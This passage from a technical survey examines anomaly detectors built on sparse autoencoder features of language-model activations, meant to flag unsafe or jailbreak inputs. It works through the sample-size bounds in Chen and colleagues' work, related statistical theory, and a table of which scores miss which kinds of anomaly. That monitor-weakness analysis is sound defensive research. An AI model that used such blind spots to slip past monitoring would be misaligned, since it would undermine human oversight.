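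It would also be better to find the neighbours without using the SAE features being counted, for example from distances between the original activations or with a second SAE trained on different normal inputs. Hübotter and colleagues found that neighbours chosen in CLIP's embedding space were about as similar in SAE features as neighbours chosen by those features, so this may be practical for language models too. The test should also include neighbourhoods that span several datasets and final words. Osman and colleagues found that an activation's nearest neighbours often come from texts that end in the same word, which could make their supports more alike than the texts' content alone would.

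The strict union counts a feature even if it activates only slightly in a single input, so the measurement should include counts at several thresholds, such as features active in at least 1% or 5% of the neighbours. These counts would distinguish a stable common support from a long list of rare features. Rare features can still cause false alarms. To measure this effect, one could count the active features of a held-out normal input that are inactive in all of its neighbours. If this count is often above zero, a detector cannot treat an unfamiliar feature as a sign of an anomaly.

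## What has been proved about learning a detector from sparse activations

On the estimation question, Chen and colleagues prove an upper bound on how often two versions of a detector disagree about a new normal input, where one is fitted to n normal inputs and the other to unlimited normal data. The detector is the simpler of their two designs, which measures how far an input's SAE features are from the nearest of K cluster centres.

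### The detector with unlimited data

Let z be the SAE feature vector of a random normal input. The number of clusters K, the mask size k and the false positive rate q are fixed in advance. Four steps then define the detector:

1. Choose the K centres that minimise the average squared Euclidean distance from z to its nearest centre. All 16,384 features count in this step.
2. Take the global mask, the k features that are most often active.
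3. Score an input by s(z) = Σ |z_j − μ_j|, where μ is the centre nearest to z and the sum runs over the features in the mask.
4. Place the threshold τ so that a share q of normal inputs score above it.

If the mask keeps only features 1 and 2, and the nearest centre has the values 3 and 1 there, then an input with the values 5 and 0 scores |5 − 3| + |0 − 1| = 3, whatever its other features are.

The fitted detector estimates the centres and the frequencies from n normal inputs. In the main theorem it still uses the exact threshold τ.

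### The assumptions and the bound

The n inputs must be independent draws from one distribution. The theorem also makes three assumptions about that distribution:

- Clusters are bounded. Within each cluster, the masked features have an average squared distance of at most v² from the centre, and their distance never exceeds B.
- The mask has a clear edge. The k-th most frequent feature is active more often than the next one, by a gap γ above zero.
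- Scores do not crowd around the threshold. For every t, the probability that a normal input scores within t of τ is at most A·t, for some constant A.

Let π_min be the probability of the smallest cluster, and let s_max be the largest number of masked features that vary within any one cluster. Two further quantities describe clustering errors. One, η, is the share of new normal inputs that the fitted centres assign to a different cluster than the ideal centres would. The other, ρ, is the largest error in any masked centre that results from grouping the training inputs wrongly. Suppose that

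n π_min ≥ 8 ln(4K/δ) and n ≥ 8 ln(4 × 16,384/δ) / γ²

Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the two detectors disagree on at most a share

η + A·ε, where ε = ρ + √( 2 s_max / (n π_min) ) × ( v + B √(2 ln(4K/δ)) )

of new normal inputs.

### How the proof works

The first step of the proof is to show that every cluster receives enough data. A cluster of probability π receives nπ of the n inputs on average, and the probability that it receives less than half of that is at most e^(−nπ/8), by the Chernoff bound. The first condition on n makes it unlikely that any of the K clusters falls short.

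The average of r independent vectors from a cluster estimates the cluster's mean with an expected Euclidean error of at most v/√r. Replacing one vector moves the average by at most 2B/r, so the error rarely exceeds its expected value by much. Neither bound depends explicitly on the number of coordinates.

The score uses L1 distance, however, and an L1 error can be up to √s_max times the Euclidean error. An error of Euclidean length 1 spread evenly over 400 features is 0.05 in each, which adds up to 20. Spread over 22 features, it adds up to only 4.7. Masked features that never vary within a cluster contribute no error, which is where the proof uses local sparsity.

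The second condition on n ensures that the fitted mask is exactly right. It makes all 16,384 estimated frequencies accurate to within γ/4, so no feature outside the true mask can rank above one inside it. The probability of a larger error in an average of n yes-or-no observations falls exponentially with n, so the n required to cover all the features at once grows only with the logarithm of their number.

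If the mask is right and an input is assigned to the right cluster, its fitted score differs from its ideal score by at most ε. The fitted and ideal detectors can therefore disagree on such an input only if its ideal score is within ε of the threshold, and at most a share A·ε of inputs have scores that close. Inputs assigned to the wrong cluster add at most η to the share on which the detectors disagree.

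The theorem avoids the very slow convergence rates of density estimation because the detector learns only K averages and a ranking of frequencies, which is much simpler than learning the full distribution of normal activations.

### Checking the conditions with the experimental settings

The calculations below put Chen and colleagues' settings into these formulas, with δ = 0.05 and the 165,000 inputs used for fitting. Chen and colleagues do not do this themselves.

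With K = 100, the smallest cluster must have an expected size of at least 72 inputs. If the clusters were equal in size, each would have 1,650, well above that minimum. But two of the 100 clusters in LLaMA3-8B contain fewer than ten of the normal inputs that Chen and colleagues scored. If those inputs came only from the held-out fifth of the data, the same two clusters would have roughly 40 training inputs at most.

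The condition on the mask is much harder to meet. It requires a gap in frequency of at least 0.026 between the last feature in the mask and the first one outside it. Frequencies lie between 0 and 1, so the k gaps from the most frequent feature down to the first one outside the mask average at most 1/k. For a mask of 400 features, that is 0.0025, and a gap of that size would require 18 million inputs. Individual gaps can be larger, but at most 38 mask sizes can have one above 0.026.

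Even if the mask is right and clustering adds no error, the theorem's bound is weak. Every normal input scores between 0 and B√s_max, so all of them lie within B√s_max of the threshold. The constant A therefore cannot be smaller than 1/(B√s_max). Substituting this value gives

A·ε ≥ 2 √( ln(4K/δ) / (n π_min) )

The table shows this minimum for clusters of equal size, the most favourable case, alongside the largest possible average gap.

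| Model | Clusters K | Mask size k | Largest possible average gap (0.026 needed) | Smallest possible bound on disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 50 | 25 | 0.04 | 10% |
| GPT-oss-20B | 50 | 50 | 0.02 | 10% |
| Ministral-8B | 50 | 200 | 0.005 | 10% |
| LLaMA3-8B, Qwen3-8B | 100 | 400 | 0.0025 | 15% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 200 | 100 | 0.01 | 22% |

With q set to 5%, the ideal detector flags 5% of normal inputs, so a detector that never flags anything disagrees with it on exactly those 5%. A guarantee of at most 10% or 15% disagreement therefore does not rule out a fitted detector that flags nothing. With 100 clusters, the bound's minimum falls below 5% only at about 1.4 million inputs. This minimum does not depend on s_max, so greater local sparsity cannot lower it.

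A weak upper bound is not evidence that the detector is inaccurate. One could measure its stability directly by fitting two detectors to separate samples and comparing which inputs they flag. The gap condition also comes partly from the method of proof, since features with nearly equal frequencies can replace each other without much effect on the score. In LLaMA3-8B, enlarging the mask from 400 to 1,600 features left the AUROC at 0.937. Chen and colleagues prove a variant without the gap condition for a mask chosen before the sample is drawn, for instance on separate data.

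### Errors from clustering

The theorem's bound depends on the clustering errors ρ and η, but the theorem does not prove that they are small. Chen and colleagues add two results that relate these errors to simpler quantities.

Let H be the largest total strength of the masked features in any training input. If a share η_tr of the training inputs is in the wrong cluster, and this share is at most π_min/4, then

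ρ ≤ 8 H η_tr / π_min

For 100 equal clusters, keeping this limit below 1% of H allows only about two misassigned inputs out of 165,000.

The result for new inputs depends on how accurate the centres are over all 16,384 features. A new input can change cluster only if its distances to the two nearest ideal centres differ by at most twice the largest error in any centre. If these distances are nearly equal, as they tend to be in high dimensions, many inputs could meet this condition. Masking does not help, because the detector assigns clusters before it applies the mask. Chen and colleagues say that masking the score cannot remove any dependence on dimension in the clustering.

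Their measurements on five models give some idea of how large the errors are. For each cluster, they compared the share of training inputs with the share of held-out normal inputs. The total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences, was between 0.10 and 0.17. Another of their propositions shows that this distance is at most the sum of η_tr, η and a sampling error. For GPT-oss-20B, with about 41,000 held-out inputs, the sampling error accounts for at most 0.036 of the measured 0.17 at 95% confidence, so η_tr + η is at least 13%. The same calculation gives at least 5% for each of the other four models.

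Another explanation is that the training and held-out sets contain different mixes of inputs, perhaps because of how the data were split. The inputs are then not drawn from a single distribution, so the theorem does not apply. Chen and colleagues present the comparison of cluster shares only as a check on one aspect of generalisation, and warn that different clusterings can produce the same shares.

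### The claimed rate and the proved one

In their introduction, Chen and colleagues describe the bound as logarithmic in the number of SAE features and in the number of activation coordinates, and linear in the local sparsity, but their theory section supports only part of this.

The sample size required to recover the mask depends on the logarithm of the number of features, but the gap γ matters far more. If γ is about 1/k, the required sample grows with k². The theorem does not depend on the number of activation coordinates, because it takes the SAE as given and does not bound the error of training it.

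If the clusters are equal and A·v and A·B are bounded, the number of inputs n needed for a sampling error of e is of order K·s_max/e², up to logarithms, where K is the number of clusters and s_max is the largest number of features that vary within a cluster. If K and s_max are both at most of order s_loc, the average number of features that a neighbourhood activates, the error is of order s_loc/√n, so the number of inputs needed for a given error grows with the square of s_loc. Chen and colleagues call these assumptions additional scaling conditions and note that pointwise sparsity does not imply them.

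The value of s_max is also unlikely to be much smaller than the size of the mask. It is the largest number of masked features that vary within any one cluster, counting even those that vary rarely. The mask contains the most common features in the whole sample, so nearly all 400 probably vary in at least one cluster.

The theorem also requires an SAE trained on separate data, but Chen and colleagues trained theirs on the same pool of normal inputs they used for the detector. They note that freezing the SAE afterwards does not make it independent of those inputs, and that the theory does not cover the choice of settings.

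### Low rank would serve the proof as well

The centres are easy to estimate because the total variance within each cluster is small. Dense activations of low rank can also have this property, and the proof does not require each input to have few active features.

To see how much a smaller s_max helps, suppose that s_max features vary independently in every cluster, each following a Gaussian with standard deviation 1. Let K be 100, with equal clusters and no clustering errors, and let B equal v, which is generous because a Gaussian has no strict limit. The bound A·ε is then about 0.098 × √s_max. With 400 features, the bound is 1.96, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. Reducing s_max to 22 lowers the bound to 0.46, still far above 5%.

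Suppose instead that the raw activations in each cluster vary in 22 directions, none aligned with a coordinate axis. All 4,096 coordinates then vary, so the L1 version of the bound is weaker. But if the detector uses Euclidean distance, the same argument works without the conversion to L1 and its factor of √s_max, and gives a bound of about 0.39. The theorem is therefore not a reason to prefer a sparse description to a low-rank one.

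### Estimation without separation

Everything so far concerns normal inputs, so the theorem leaves the separation question open.

Chen and colleagues extend the comparison to harmful inputs by adding assumptions about them. The scores of harmful inputs must also not be concentrated near the threshold, and the result includes a term for the share of harmful inputs that change cluster. If these terms are small, the fitted detector catches nearly the same share of harmful inputs as the ideal one, though that share may be low.

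### An example where the mask is decisive

One of their propositions does address separation, using an artificial example where masking turns a useless score into a perfect one. Each input has one strong feature and D weak ones. The strong feature is always active, and its strength is drawn uniformly from between 1 and 2 for normal inputs and between 3 and 4 for harmful ones. Each weak feature is active with probability D^(−1/2), at strength D^(−1/8), independently of the others and of whether the input is harmful.

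There is one cluster, and the mask keeps one feature. It selects the strong feature because that feature is always active. The centre has the value 1.5 for this feature, so normal inputs score at most 0.5, harmful inputs score at least 1.5, and the AUROC is 1.

Without the mask, every weak feature adds to the distance. About √D of them are active per input, and this number fluctuates by about D^(1/4). Multiplying that by the strength of each feature gives a fluctuation in the score of about D^(1/8), which grows without limit as D increases. Harmful inputs still score 1.75 higher on average, so the AUROC tends to 0.5. This happens even when the centre is known exactly, so more data would not help.

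The AUROC of the unmasked score falls very slowly as the number of features grows. With 16,384 features in total, about 128 weak features are active per input, each at strength 0.30. The score of a normal input then has a standard deviation of about 3.3, and the AUROC is 0.65. At a 5% false positive rate, the score detects about 13% of harmful inputs. The AUROC falls to 0.55 only at about 90 million features. Mahalanobis distance does worse, with an AUROC of about 0.51 at 16,384 features, because it gives more weight to features that vary little.

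So accumulated noise can hide a strong signal even in very sparse data. But a score based on the exact density of normal inputs would separate the groups perfectly without a mask, because a normal input never has a strength above 2 in the strong feature. The example therefore does not show that sparse detectors generally need a mask.

The mask also works only because the informative feature is the most common one. If the strong feature instead had the same distribution in both groups, and each harmful input activated one of the weak features at strength 100, the masked score would have an AUROC of 0.5, while the unmasked score would separate the groups almost perfectly. Removing features always tightens the bound on estimation error, but Chen and colleagues caution that a tighter bound does not mean better classification.

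### Setting the threshold from a sample

A real detector also has to estimate its threshold. Suppose it takes the threshold from m normal inputs that played no part in fitting the centres or the mask. Chen and colleagues show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true false positive rate is at most

q + √( ln(2/δ) / (2m) )

For a 5% target and δ = 0.05, this is 5.7% with 41,000 inputs and 9.3% with 1,000. These figures are conservative because the formula covers all thresholds at once. An exact calculation for the 5% threshold alone gives about 6.3% with 1,000 inputs.

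This guarantee is much more useful than the main theorem because it holds for any score, sparse or dense, however badly the centres were estimated. It mainly requires future normal inputs to come from the same distribution as the m inputs, which a benign shift would violate. In their experiments, Chen and colleagues set no separate threshold and read the catch rates from the evaluation data.

The guarantee also holds only on average over all normal inputs. In LLaMA3-8B, 98 clusters contain at least ten normal inputs. A single threshold with an overall false positive rate of 5% flags no normal inputs in 71 of these clusters, but more than half of the normal inputs in seven others. Someone whose ordinary requests fall into one of those seven would see frequent false alarms.

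A fitted threshold can control false positives and still be far from the ideal one. If few normal inputs score near τ, a large change in the threshold barely alters the false positive rate but may change whether many harmful inputs are flagged. Chen and colleagues therefore also need to assume a minimum density of normal scores near τ to bound the error in the threshold.

### How much data a dictionary needs

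Research on dictionary learning, which has the same aim as training an SAE, addresses the step that the theorem takes as given. *The Sample Complexity of Dictionary Learning* (2010) limits how much worse the average reconstruction error can be on new data than on the training sample. With d coordinates, p dictionary vectors, m observations and a limit λ on the total strength of each combination, the difference is of order

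√( d p ln(mλ) / m )

For an SAE with 4,096 coordinates and 16,384 features, d × p is about 67 million. Chen and colleagues trained each SAE on about 206,000 activations, so √(dp/m) is about 18 before including the logarithm. If the activations have length 1, predicting zero gives an error of 1, so this bound is useless here. It cannot become useful until m exceeds 67 million, and the required sample size grows in proportion to d rather than log d.

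When each observation may use at most k dictionary vectors, a similar bound holds with k in place of λ, but it requires the dictionary vectors to be nearly perpendicular. *Dimensionality-Dependent Generalization Bounds for k-Dimensional Coding Schemes* (2016) removes this requirement. In *On The Sample Complexity of Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2014), Seibert, Kleinsteuber and colleagues extend the analysis to several other measures of sparsity.

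Some bounds don't depend on the number of coordinates. *On the Sample Complexity of Predictive Sparse Coding* (2012) studies dictionaries trained together with a supervised predictor. It gives a bound of order √(p²s/m), where p is the dictionary size, s is the largest number of active features in any training example, and m is the number of training examples. This bound grows in proportion to p, and for 16,384 features, 66 of them active, and 165,000 examples, it comes to about 330. The paper's bounds also depend on the stability of the sparse codes, meaning how little they change when the dictionary changes slightly.

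Measuring the error on held-out data is an easy way to check how well an SAE reconstructs new activations, and it requires none of this theory. It is harder to establish that the SAE has found the true features. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) explains that a sparse code can be recovered uniquely only if the dictionary meets certain conditions, such as low similarity between every pair of vectors, and that it is poorly understood whether SAEs meet them. It also argues that the usual encoder is too limited to compute the solutions that the existing theory covers.

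The theorem holds for any fixed dictionary, so the detector does not need the true features. But each dictionary defines its own ideal detector, with its own clusters and mask. SAEs trained from different random starts share only some of their features, so two detectors fitted on different SAEs could each closely match its own ideal detector and still flag different inputs.

### Guarantees for nearest-neighbour scores

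Other finite-sample results concern detectors that use no dictionary at all. *Anomaly Detection with Score functions based on Nearest Neighbor Graphs* (2009) scores a new input by the share of normal examples that are at least as far from their own K-th neighbour as the input is from its K-th neighbour. A low share means that the input is unusual. With m examples and K = c·m^(2/5), the probability that this score differs from its average over samples by more than t is at most

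2 exp( −2t² m^(1/5) / (c² γ_d²) )

where γ_d is the number of cones of angle 30 degrees needed to cover all directions in d dimensions. This number exceeds a million at d = 20, while m^(1/5) is only about 11 for 165,000 examples, so the bound is useless even in 20 dimensions. The same paper finds that convergence is faster if the data lie on a lower-dimensional surface and the method measures distances along it.

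*Statistical Analysis of Nearest Neighbor Methods for Anomaly Detection* (2019) proves much better bounds on the distance to the k-th neighbour itself. They limit the error in using the measured distance to estimate the radius of a ball that contains a share k/n of the whole distribution. If the bound has to hold at every point of the space simultaneously, the error vanishes as long as d/n tends to zero. The bound does not depend on the dimension d if it only has to hold at the sample points. With k = 20 and n = 165,000, and ignoring a constant factor, the bound for the whole space is 1.27 at d = 4,096 and 0.0075 at d = 20, while the bound at the sample points is about 0.001 for both.

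The same reasoning should apply to a new normal input drawn independently of the sample, because the reasoning requires only the distances from that one input. A detector can therefore estimate nearest-neighbour distances for ordinary inputs in 4,096 dimensions without sparsity, although accurate estimates do not restore lost contrast. The bound for the whole space still matters against an attacker, who can search for a point where the estimate is wrong.

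## Where an anomaly shows: in a few features, in their strength, or outside the dictionary

So far, sparsity has been a property of normal inputs. A detector can also assume that an anomaly changes only a few features, and neither assumption implies the other. A jailbreak could slightly change the strengths of all 70 features common in its cluster, which would be a widespread change in very sparse data. Normal data could also follow a round Gaussian, with no sparsity, and an anomaly could still shift only one coordinate.

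The second assumption matters for the separation question because it determines how a score should combine evidence from thousands of features, even when the normal distribution is known exactly.

### One large deviation or many small ones

Suppose that each of 16,384 features follows an independent standard Gaussian on normal inputs. The two simplest scores are the largest absolute value and the sum of squares. *Global testing under sparse alternatives* (Arias-Castro, Candès and Plan, 2011) compares them when one of p coordinates has shifted. The maximum can detect the shift if it is of order √(2 ln p), while the sum of squares requires a shift of order p^(1/4).

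For p = 16,384, √(2 ln p) is 4.4. With the false positive rate set at exactly 5%, the maximum catches half of the anomalies at a shift of 4.6 standard deviations. The sum of squares needs about 17, by the earlier formula for accumulated noise. The order reverses when the shift is spread thinly over all the features:

| Anomaly | Caught by the maximum | Caught by the sum of squares |
|---|---|---|
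| One feature shifted by 4.6 | 50% | 6% |
| One feature shifted by 17 | 100% | 50% |
| All features shifted by 0.13 | 6% | 50% |
| All features shifted by 0.73 | 50% | 100% |

The best score depends on what we know about the shifts. As Arias-Castro and colleagues explain, the sum of squares has the highest worst-case detection rate if we know only that the squared shifts add up to at least some amount. If we know only that at least one shift exceeds some size, the maximum has the highest worst-case rate when p is large, and no score can be best in both cases.

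### Higher criticism

Between these extremes, an anomaly may shift a few dozen features by a moderate amount. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, study a score for this case. It builds on the statistician John Tukey's proposal to test whether the number of significant results is itself surprising. In his example, a psychologist runs 250 tests and finds 11 significant at the 5% level, fewer than the 12.5 expected by chance.

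Higher criticism does this at every level of significance and keeps the most surprising result. Let N(t) be the number of features above t, and p(t) the probability that a normal feature exceeds t. The score is

HC = max over t of ( N(t) − n p(t) ) / √( n p(t)(1 − p(t)) )

where n is the number of features.

If an anomaly raises 48 of the 16,384 features by 2.5 standard deviations each, the sum of squares catches 50% of such anomalies at a 5% false positive rate, and the maximum catches 67%. Counting the features above 3.5 standard deviations works better. Normal inputs have 3.8 such features on average and anomalous inputs have 11.4, so flagging every input with at least eight catches 88% of anomalies at a 4% false positive rate. Higher criticism is somewhat less sensitive than this count because it has to search for a good cut-off instead of starting with one.

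### The detection boundary

The theory describes how large the shifts have to be. Donoho and Jin let a share n^(−β) of the features shift by √(2r ln n), so that β measures how rare the shifted features are and r how strong the shift is. Building on earlier work by Yuri Ingster, they give a boundary

ρ(β) = β − ½ for ½ < β ≤ ¾

ρ(β) = (1 − √(1 − β))² for ¾ < β < 1

If r is below ρ(β), every test fails as n grows. If r is above it, a likelihood ratio test that uses the true values of β and r makes almost no errors. Donoho and Jin prove that higher criticism succeeds in the same region without using either value.

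The maximum succeeds only if r exceeds (1 − √(1 − β))² for every β, so it is as good as any test when β is at least ¾ but worse below that. In the first regime, the evidence is a slight excess of moderately large values, none of which would stand out on its own. In the second, the few largest values are enough. Putting n = 16,384 into the formulas gives these shifts, in standard deviations:

| Number of shifted features | β | Smallest detectable shift | Shift needed by the maximum |
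|---|---|---|---|
| 79 | 0.55 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 49 | 0.60 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 11 | 0.75 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

Arias-Castro and colleagues show that the sum of squares is essentially optimal when β is below ½, which here means more than 128 shifted features.

These limits are at best a rough guide for real dictionaries. Close to the boundary, the theory applies only when n is enormous. Donoho and Jin calculate one case, with β = ½ and r = 0.05, in which even with ten billion features the expected excess is still smaller than the typical score of normal data. The theory also assumes independent features, whereas SAE features often occur together. According to *Statistical Limits of Sparse Mixture Detection* (2021), higher criticism reaches the boundary in many other one-dimensional problems, but it is unclear whether it can be adapted to be optimal when each observation is a vector.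 *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (2014) reports that the boundary moves if the shifted features also change in variance.

A practical detector also has to estimate how each feature is distributed on normal inputs. *Distribution-Free Tests for Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures* (2013) points out that Donoho and Jin assume this distribution is known. Estimating it is hardest for the maximum. To keep false positives at 5% over 16,384 features, the cut-off for each feature has to be a value that only about one in 320,000 normal inputs exceeds, and a sample of 165,000 inputs is too small to locate that value. A detector could flag any input that sets a new record in some feature, but a normal input sets 0.1 such records on average, so up to 10% of normal inputs would be flagged. Higher criticism is less affected because it can use more moderate values,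 such as 3.5 standard deviations, which about 38 of the 165,000 inputs would exceed in any given feature.

### A dictionary as a list of directions to check

Whether an anomaly is sparse depends on the coordinates. Suppose normal activations have variance 1 in all 4,096 directions, and an anomaly moves the activation by 5 standard deviations along one feature vector. If the vector points in a random direction, the anomaly changes each raw coordinate by only about 0.08. No single coordinate looks unusual, and the sum of squares catches only about 9% of such anomalies, as calculated earlier.

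A detector works much better with a dictionary of 16,384 vectors that includes the direction of the anomalous shift. It takes the dot product of the centred activation with each vector and uses the largest as the anomaly score. The anomaly shifts the dot product with the matching vector by the full 5 standard deviations, so the detector catches about 65% of these anomalies at a 5% false positive rate.

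Arias-Castro and colleagues prove a general version for a sparse combination of dictionary vectors with Gaussian noise added. The detection limits stay the same as for separate coordinates, even with many more vectors than coordinates, provided that most pairs of vectors are nearly perpendicular, with correlations of order 1/√p. For p = 16,384 vectors, that is about 0.008. Random vectors in 4,096 dimensions have typical correlations of 0.016, only about twice that, but learned vectors for related concepts are probably much more similar.

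This is a better reason to use feature directions than the estimation theorem. Euclidean and Mahalanobis distance treat all directions alike, apart from differences in variance, so they cannot favour the directions that represent concepts. But feature directions have this advantage only if the anomaly lies along a vector in the dictionary.

### Searching for a group of unusual neurons

Subset scanning searches for an unusual group of neurons when nobody knows in advance which ones matter. Researchers had already used it on image and audio networks when *Weakly Supervised Detection of Hallucinations in LLM Activations* (Rateike, Cintas and colleagues, 2023) applied it to two early language models, BERT and OPT.

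For every neuron and test sentence, they computed the share of reference sentences on which the neuron was at least as active. This share is an empirical p-value, which requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution. They then searched for the combination of sentences and neurons with the greatest excess of small p-values, as measured by higher criticism. There are too many combinations to try them all. But if the neurons are fixed, the best group always consists of the sentences with the largest shares of small p-values, so sorting the sentences by that share finds the best group. The algorithm alternates between choosing sentences and choosing neurons until the score stops rising.

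Rateike and colleagues tested this on statements such as "Surrey is a city in Kenya", in batches of 800, each with 80 false ones. At layer 20 of OPT, one version of the scan flagged 61% of the false statements and about 8% of the true ones. A supervised classifier trained on false statements about other topics flagged 74% of the false statements and 17% of the true ones. On BERT, about one in ten of the flagged statements was false, no better than picking statements at random.

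These results are for batches, and a detector for single inputs can't be expected to benefit in the same way. In a batch, the scan gains sensitivity because the same neurons are unusual in many false sentences. With only one sentence, the best subset at any significance level is every neuron whose p-value is below that level, so the score depends only on how many there are.

### New features

Harmful inputs could differ from normal ones in at least three ways. They could activate features that normal inputs do not, activate the usual features at unusual strengths, or contain something the SAE cannot represent.

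If an anomaly activates new features, a detector can count the active features that never occurred in the normal sample. A weighted count also includes rare features, for example by adding −ln(f) for every active feature, where f is the share of normal inputs that activate it. A feature active in half of normal inputs adds 0.7, and one active in a thousandth of them adds 6.9. Both counts ignore strength, so neither changes when a familiar feature is active at ten times its usual strength. Both also produce false alarms on harmless inputs about unfamiliar subjects.

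### Familiar features at unusual strengths

Chen and colleagues conclude that their anomaly score depends on how strongly features are active, not on which ones are. For each cluster, they listed the masked features active in more than half of the safe inputs, and made a similar list for the unsafe inputs assigned to that cluster. They measured the overlap as the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The median overlap across clusters was between 0.94 and 1.00 in all six models. In a typical cluster of LLaMA3-8B, 67 features were on both lists, three were only on the safe list and two were only on the unsafe list.

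That conclusion is reasonable for their score, which uses only the masked features. But it does not rule out that unsafe inputs activate new features, because the measurement excludes the features most likely to be new. In LLaMA3-8B, a feature that safe inputs never activate would be among the 15,984 outside the mask.

Listing only the features active in more than half of the inputs hides further differences. A feature active in 5% of safe inputs and 45% of unsafe ones is on neither list. Or suppose a cluster contains ten kinds of harm in equal numbers, each with five features of its own that no safe input activates. Each of these features is active in only a tenth of the unsafe inputs, so none is listed, and the two lists could overlap perfectly even without a mask. Counting the unfamiliar features in each input would still catch every unsafe one.

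The method also introduces a selection effect, because it compares unsafe inputs only with the safe inputs they most resemble. A more informative test would cover all 16,384 features and count, for each unsafe input, the active features that are rare among the safe inputs in its cluster. The same count on held-out safe inputs would provide the baseline.

Other results support the role of strength only indirectly. Chen and colleagues compare the L1, L2 and Mahalanobis distances, none of which is binary, so this comparison doesn't test their claim that scores based on strength beat a binary alternative. They tried binary features only for clustering. They also found that scoring all SAE features instead of the masked ones did not improve detection on any of the five larger models. This is some evidence that there are no informative features outside the mask, but L1 distance is a sum over features,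 so noise from thousands of them could easily hide a few informative ones.

If strength carries the signal, it may change in a few features or in many. L1 distance gives the same score to one feature that is off by 67 and to 67 features that are each off by 1. L2 distance gives 67 in the first case and 8.2 in the second, so it gives more weight to concentrated changes. In Chen and colleagues' comparison, the AUROCs of the two distances differed by at most 0.012 on four of the six models. L2 was better on GPT-oss-20B (0.883 versus 0.851) and L1 on Gemma-4-26B (0.762 versus 0.727). Whether the change is concentrated or spread out may therefore differ between models, but the comparison did not include a maximum or higher criticism as scores.

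A similar pattern appears in image models. *Sparsity as a Key* describes SAEs trained on networks that sort photographs into 1,000 classes, and tests them on images that belong to none of those classes. Such an image activated the main features of the class the network assigned to it, but more weakly than true members of the class did. It hardly activated the main features of unrelated classes. Again there is a selection effect, because the network presumably assigned the class based on these similarities.

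The detector in that work divides each image's feature strengths by their total before comparing them with the average profile of the class, so it uses only relative strengths. On one network, its AUROC was 0.873, compared with 0.853 for Euclidean distance and 0.814 for cosine similarity. An anomaly can therefore show as a change in the balance between features as well as a rise or fall in all of them.

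### Unusual combinations

An anomaly can also combine familiar features at ordinary strengths in an unfamiliar way. Suppose two features have mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.95 on normal inputs. If an input has the values 1.5 and −1.5, neither value is unusual on its own, and neither the maximum nor the sum of squares would flag the input. But its squared Mahalanobis distance is 90, compared with an average of 2 for normal inputs.

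This approach needs a lot of data when features are sparse, because 16,384 features form about 134 million pairs. Suppose each feature is active in 0.4% of inputs, independently of the others, so that an input has about 66 active features on average. Two given features would then be active together in an average of 2.7 out of 165,000 normal inputs, and about 7% of pairs would never appear. A new normal input with 66 active features would contain 2,145 pairs, about 150 of which would be missing from those 165,000 inputs. A new pair is therefore weak evidence of an anomaly unless both features are common enough that we would expect to have seen them together.

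### A feature that the dictionary lacks

One objection to SAE-based detectors is that a dictionary trained on normal data has no entry for a feature that occurs only in anomalies. This objection applies directly to the work of Chen and colleagues, who trained their SAEs only on safe inputs. Counting new features with such an SAE could detect familiar concepts that are rare in the normal sample, but not a truly new concept.

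An SAE can partly represent a feature missing from its dictionary by making a similar feature stronger. Suppose the missing feature's vector has length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the closest vector in the dictionary. If the missing feature is active at strength 1 and only the closest dictionary feature activates in response, the SAE can account for a component of length 0.6. The remainder, of length 0.8, ends up in the reconstruction error. Some of the unusual strengths that a detector measures could therefore come from missing features.

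The first of three main replies to the objection is to train the SAE on unlabelled traffic that may contain anomalies, and to use trusted normal data only to learn which features are usual. The dictionary can then include features of anomalies without anyone labelling them. But an anomaly must already have occurred often enough in the traffic for training to give it a feature. If one input in 10,000 is anomalous, a training set of 200,000 inputs contains only 20 anomalies, which contribute very little to the average loss. This approach works better for persistent misuse than for an attack seen for the first time.

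A second reply is that anomalies may produce unusual correlations between existing features, which may be easier to find among SAE features than among raw coordinates. This could work even with an SAE trained only on normal data, as long as the anomaly is a new combination of features it already has.

The third is to use the reconstruction error itself, since an SAE that lacks an important feature should reconstruct the input unusually badly. Suppose the squared error on normal inputs averages 0.25 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and a missing feature adds 0.04. A detector with a 5% false positive rate would then catch about 20% of such anomalies. If the predictable part of the error accounts for 90% of the variance and the missing feature does not change the prediction, subtracting the predictable part, as suggested earlier, would raise the catch rate to about 81%.

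Critics ask why the autoencoder should be sparse when the detector uses its features only to rebuild the activation. An ordinary autoencoder with a narrow middle layer also reconstructs unfamiliar inputs badly and may be simpler to train. It loses whatever lies outside one low-dimensional surface, while a sparse autoencoder loses whatever it cannot build from a few dictionary vectors. Sparsity therefore has an obvious advantage only if normal inputs use different small sets of features instead of sharing a few directions.

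Chen and colleagues' second detector, LearnedMask-LoRA, uses reconstruction error. It learns a mask for each cluster and, for four of the six models, makes small adjustments to the SAE. Its AUROC was between 0.896 and 0.919 on the five larger models. The detector reconstructs the activation only from features in the mask, so any active feature outside the mask adds to the error, even if the dictionary contains it. The result therefore does not establish that unsafe inputs contain features missing from the dictionary.

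One could separate the two by measuring the error of the full SAE. If a single linear feature is missing, the errors on inputs of the same harmful kind should also share a direction, while errors with other causes may not. This check needs a collection of such inputs, so it is a way to study the detector rather than a part of it.

### Matching the score to the anomaly

Each score detects some kinds of change and misses others:

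| What the anomaly changes | Suitable score | What the score tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| One or a few features, strongly | Largest standardised deviation | Small shifts in many features |
| A few dozen features, moderately | Higher criticism | Very small shifts in most features |
| Most features, slightly | Sum of squares or L1 distance | A moderate shift in one feature |
| Which features are active | Count of unfamiliar features | Unusual strengths and missing features |
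| How features occur together | Mahalanobis distance or counts of pairs | Combinations of rare features |
| A direction outside the dictionary | Reconstruction error | Anything the dictionary can describe |

An obvious approach is to run several scores side by side. *Asymptotic Independence of the Quadratic form and Maximum of Independent Random Variables* (2022) recommends combining sums with maxima because each works well for only one kind of shift. Although both use the same data, they become independent as the number of coordinates grows. *Asymptotic Independence of the Sum and Maximum of Dependent Random Variables* (2022) finds that a combined test at level α has about the same power as the better of its two parts at level α/2. *High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions* (2026) extends the approach to data with heavier tails than a Gaussian.

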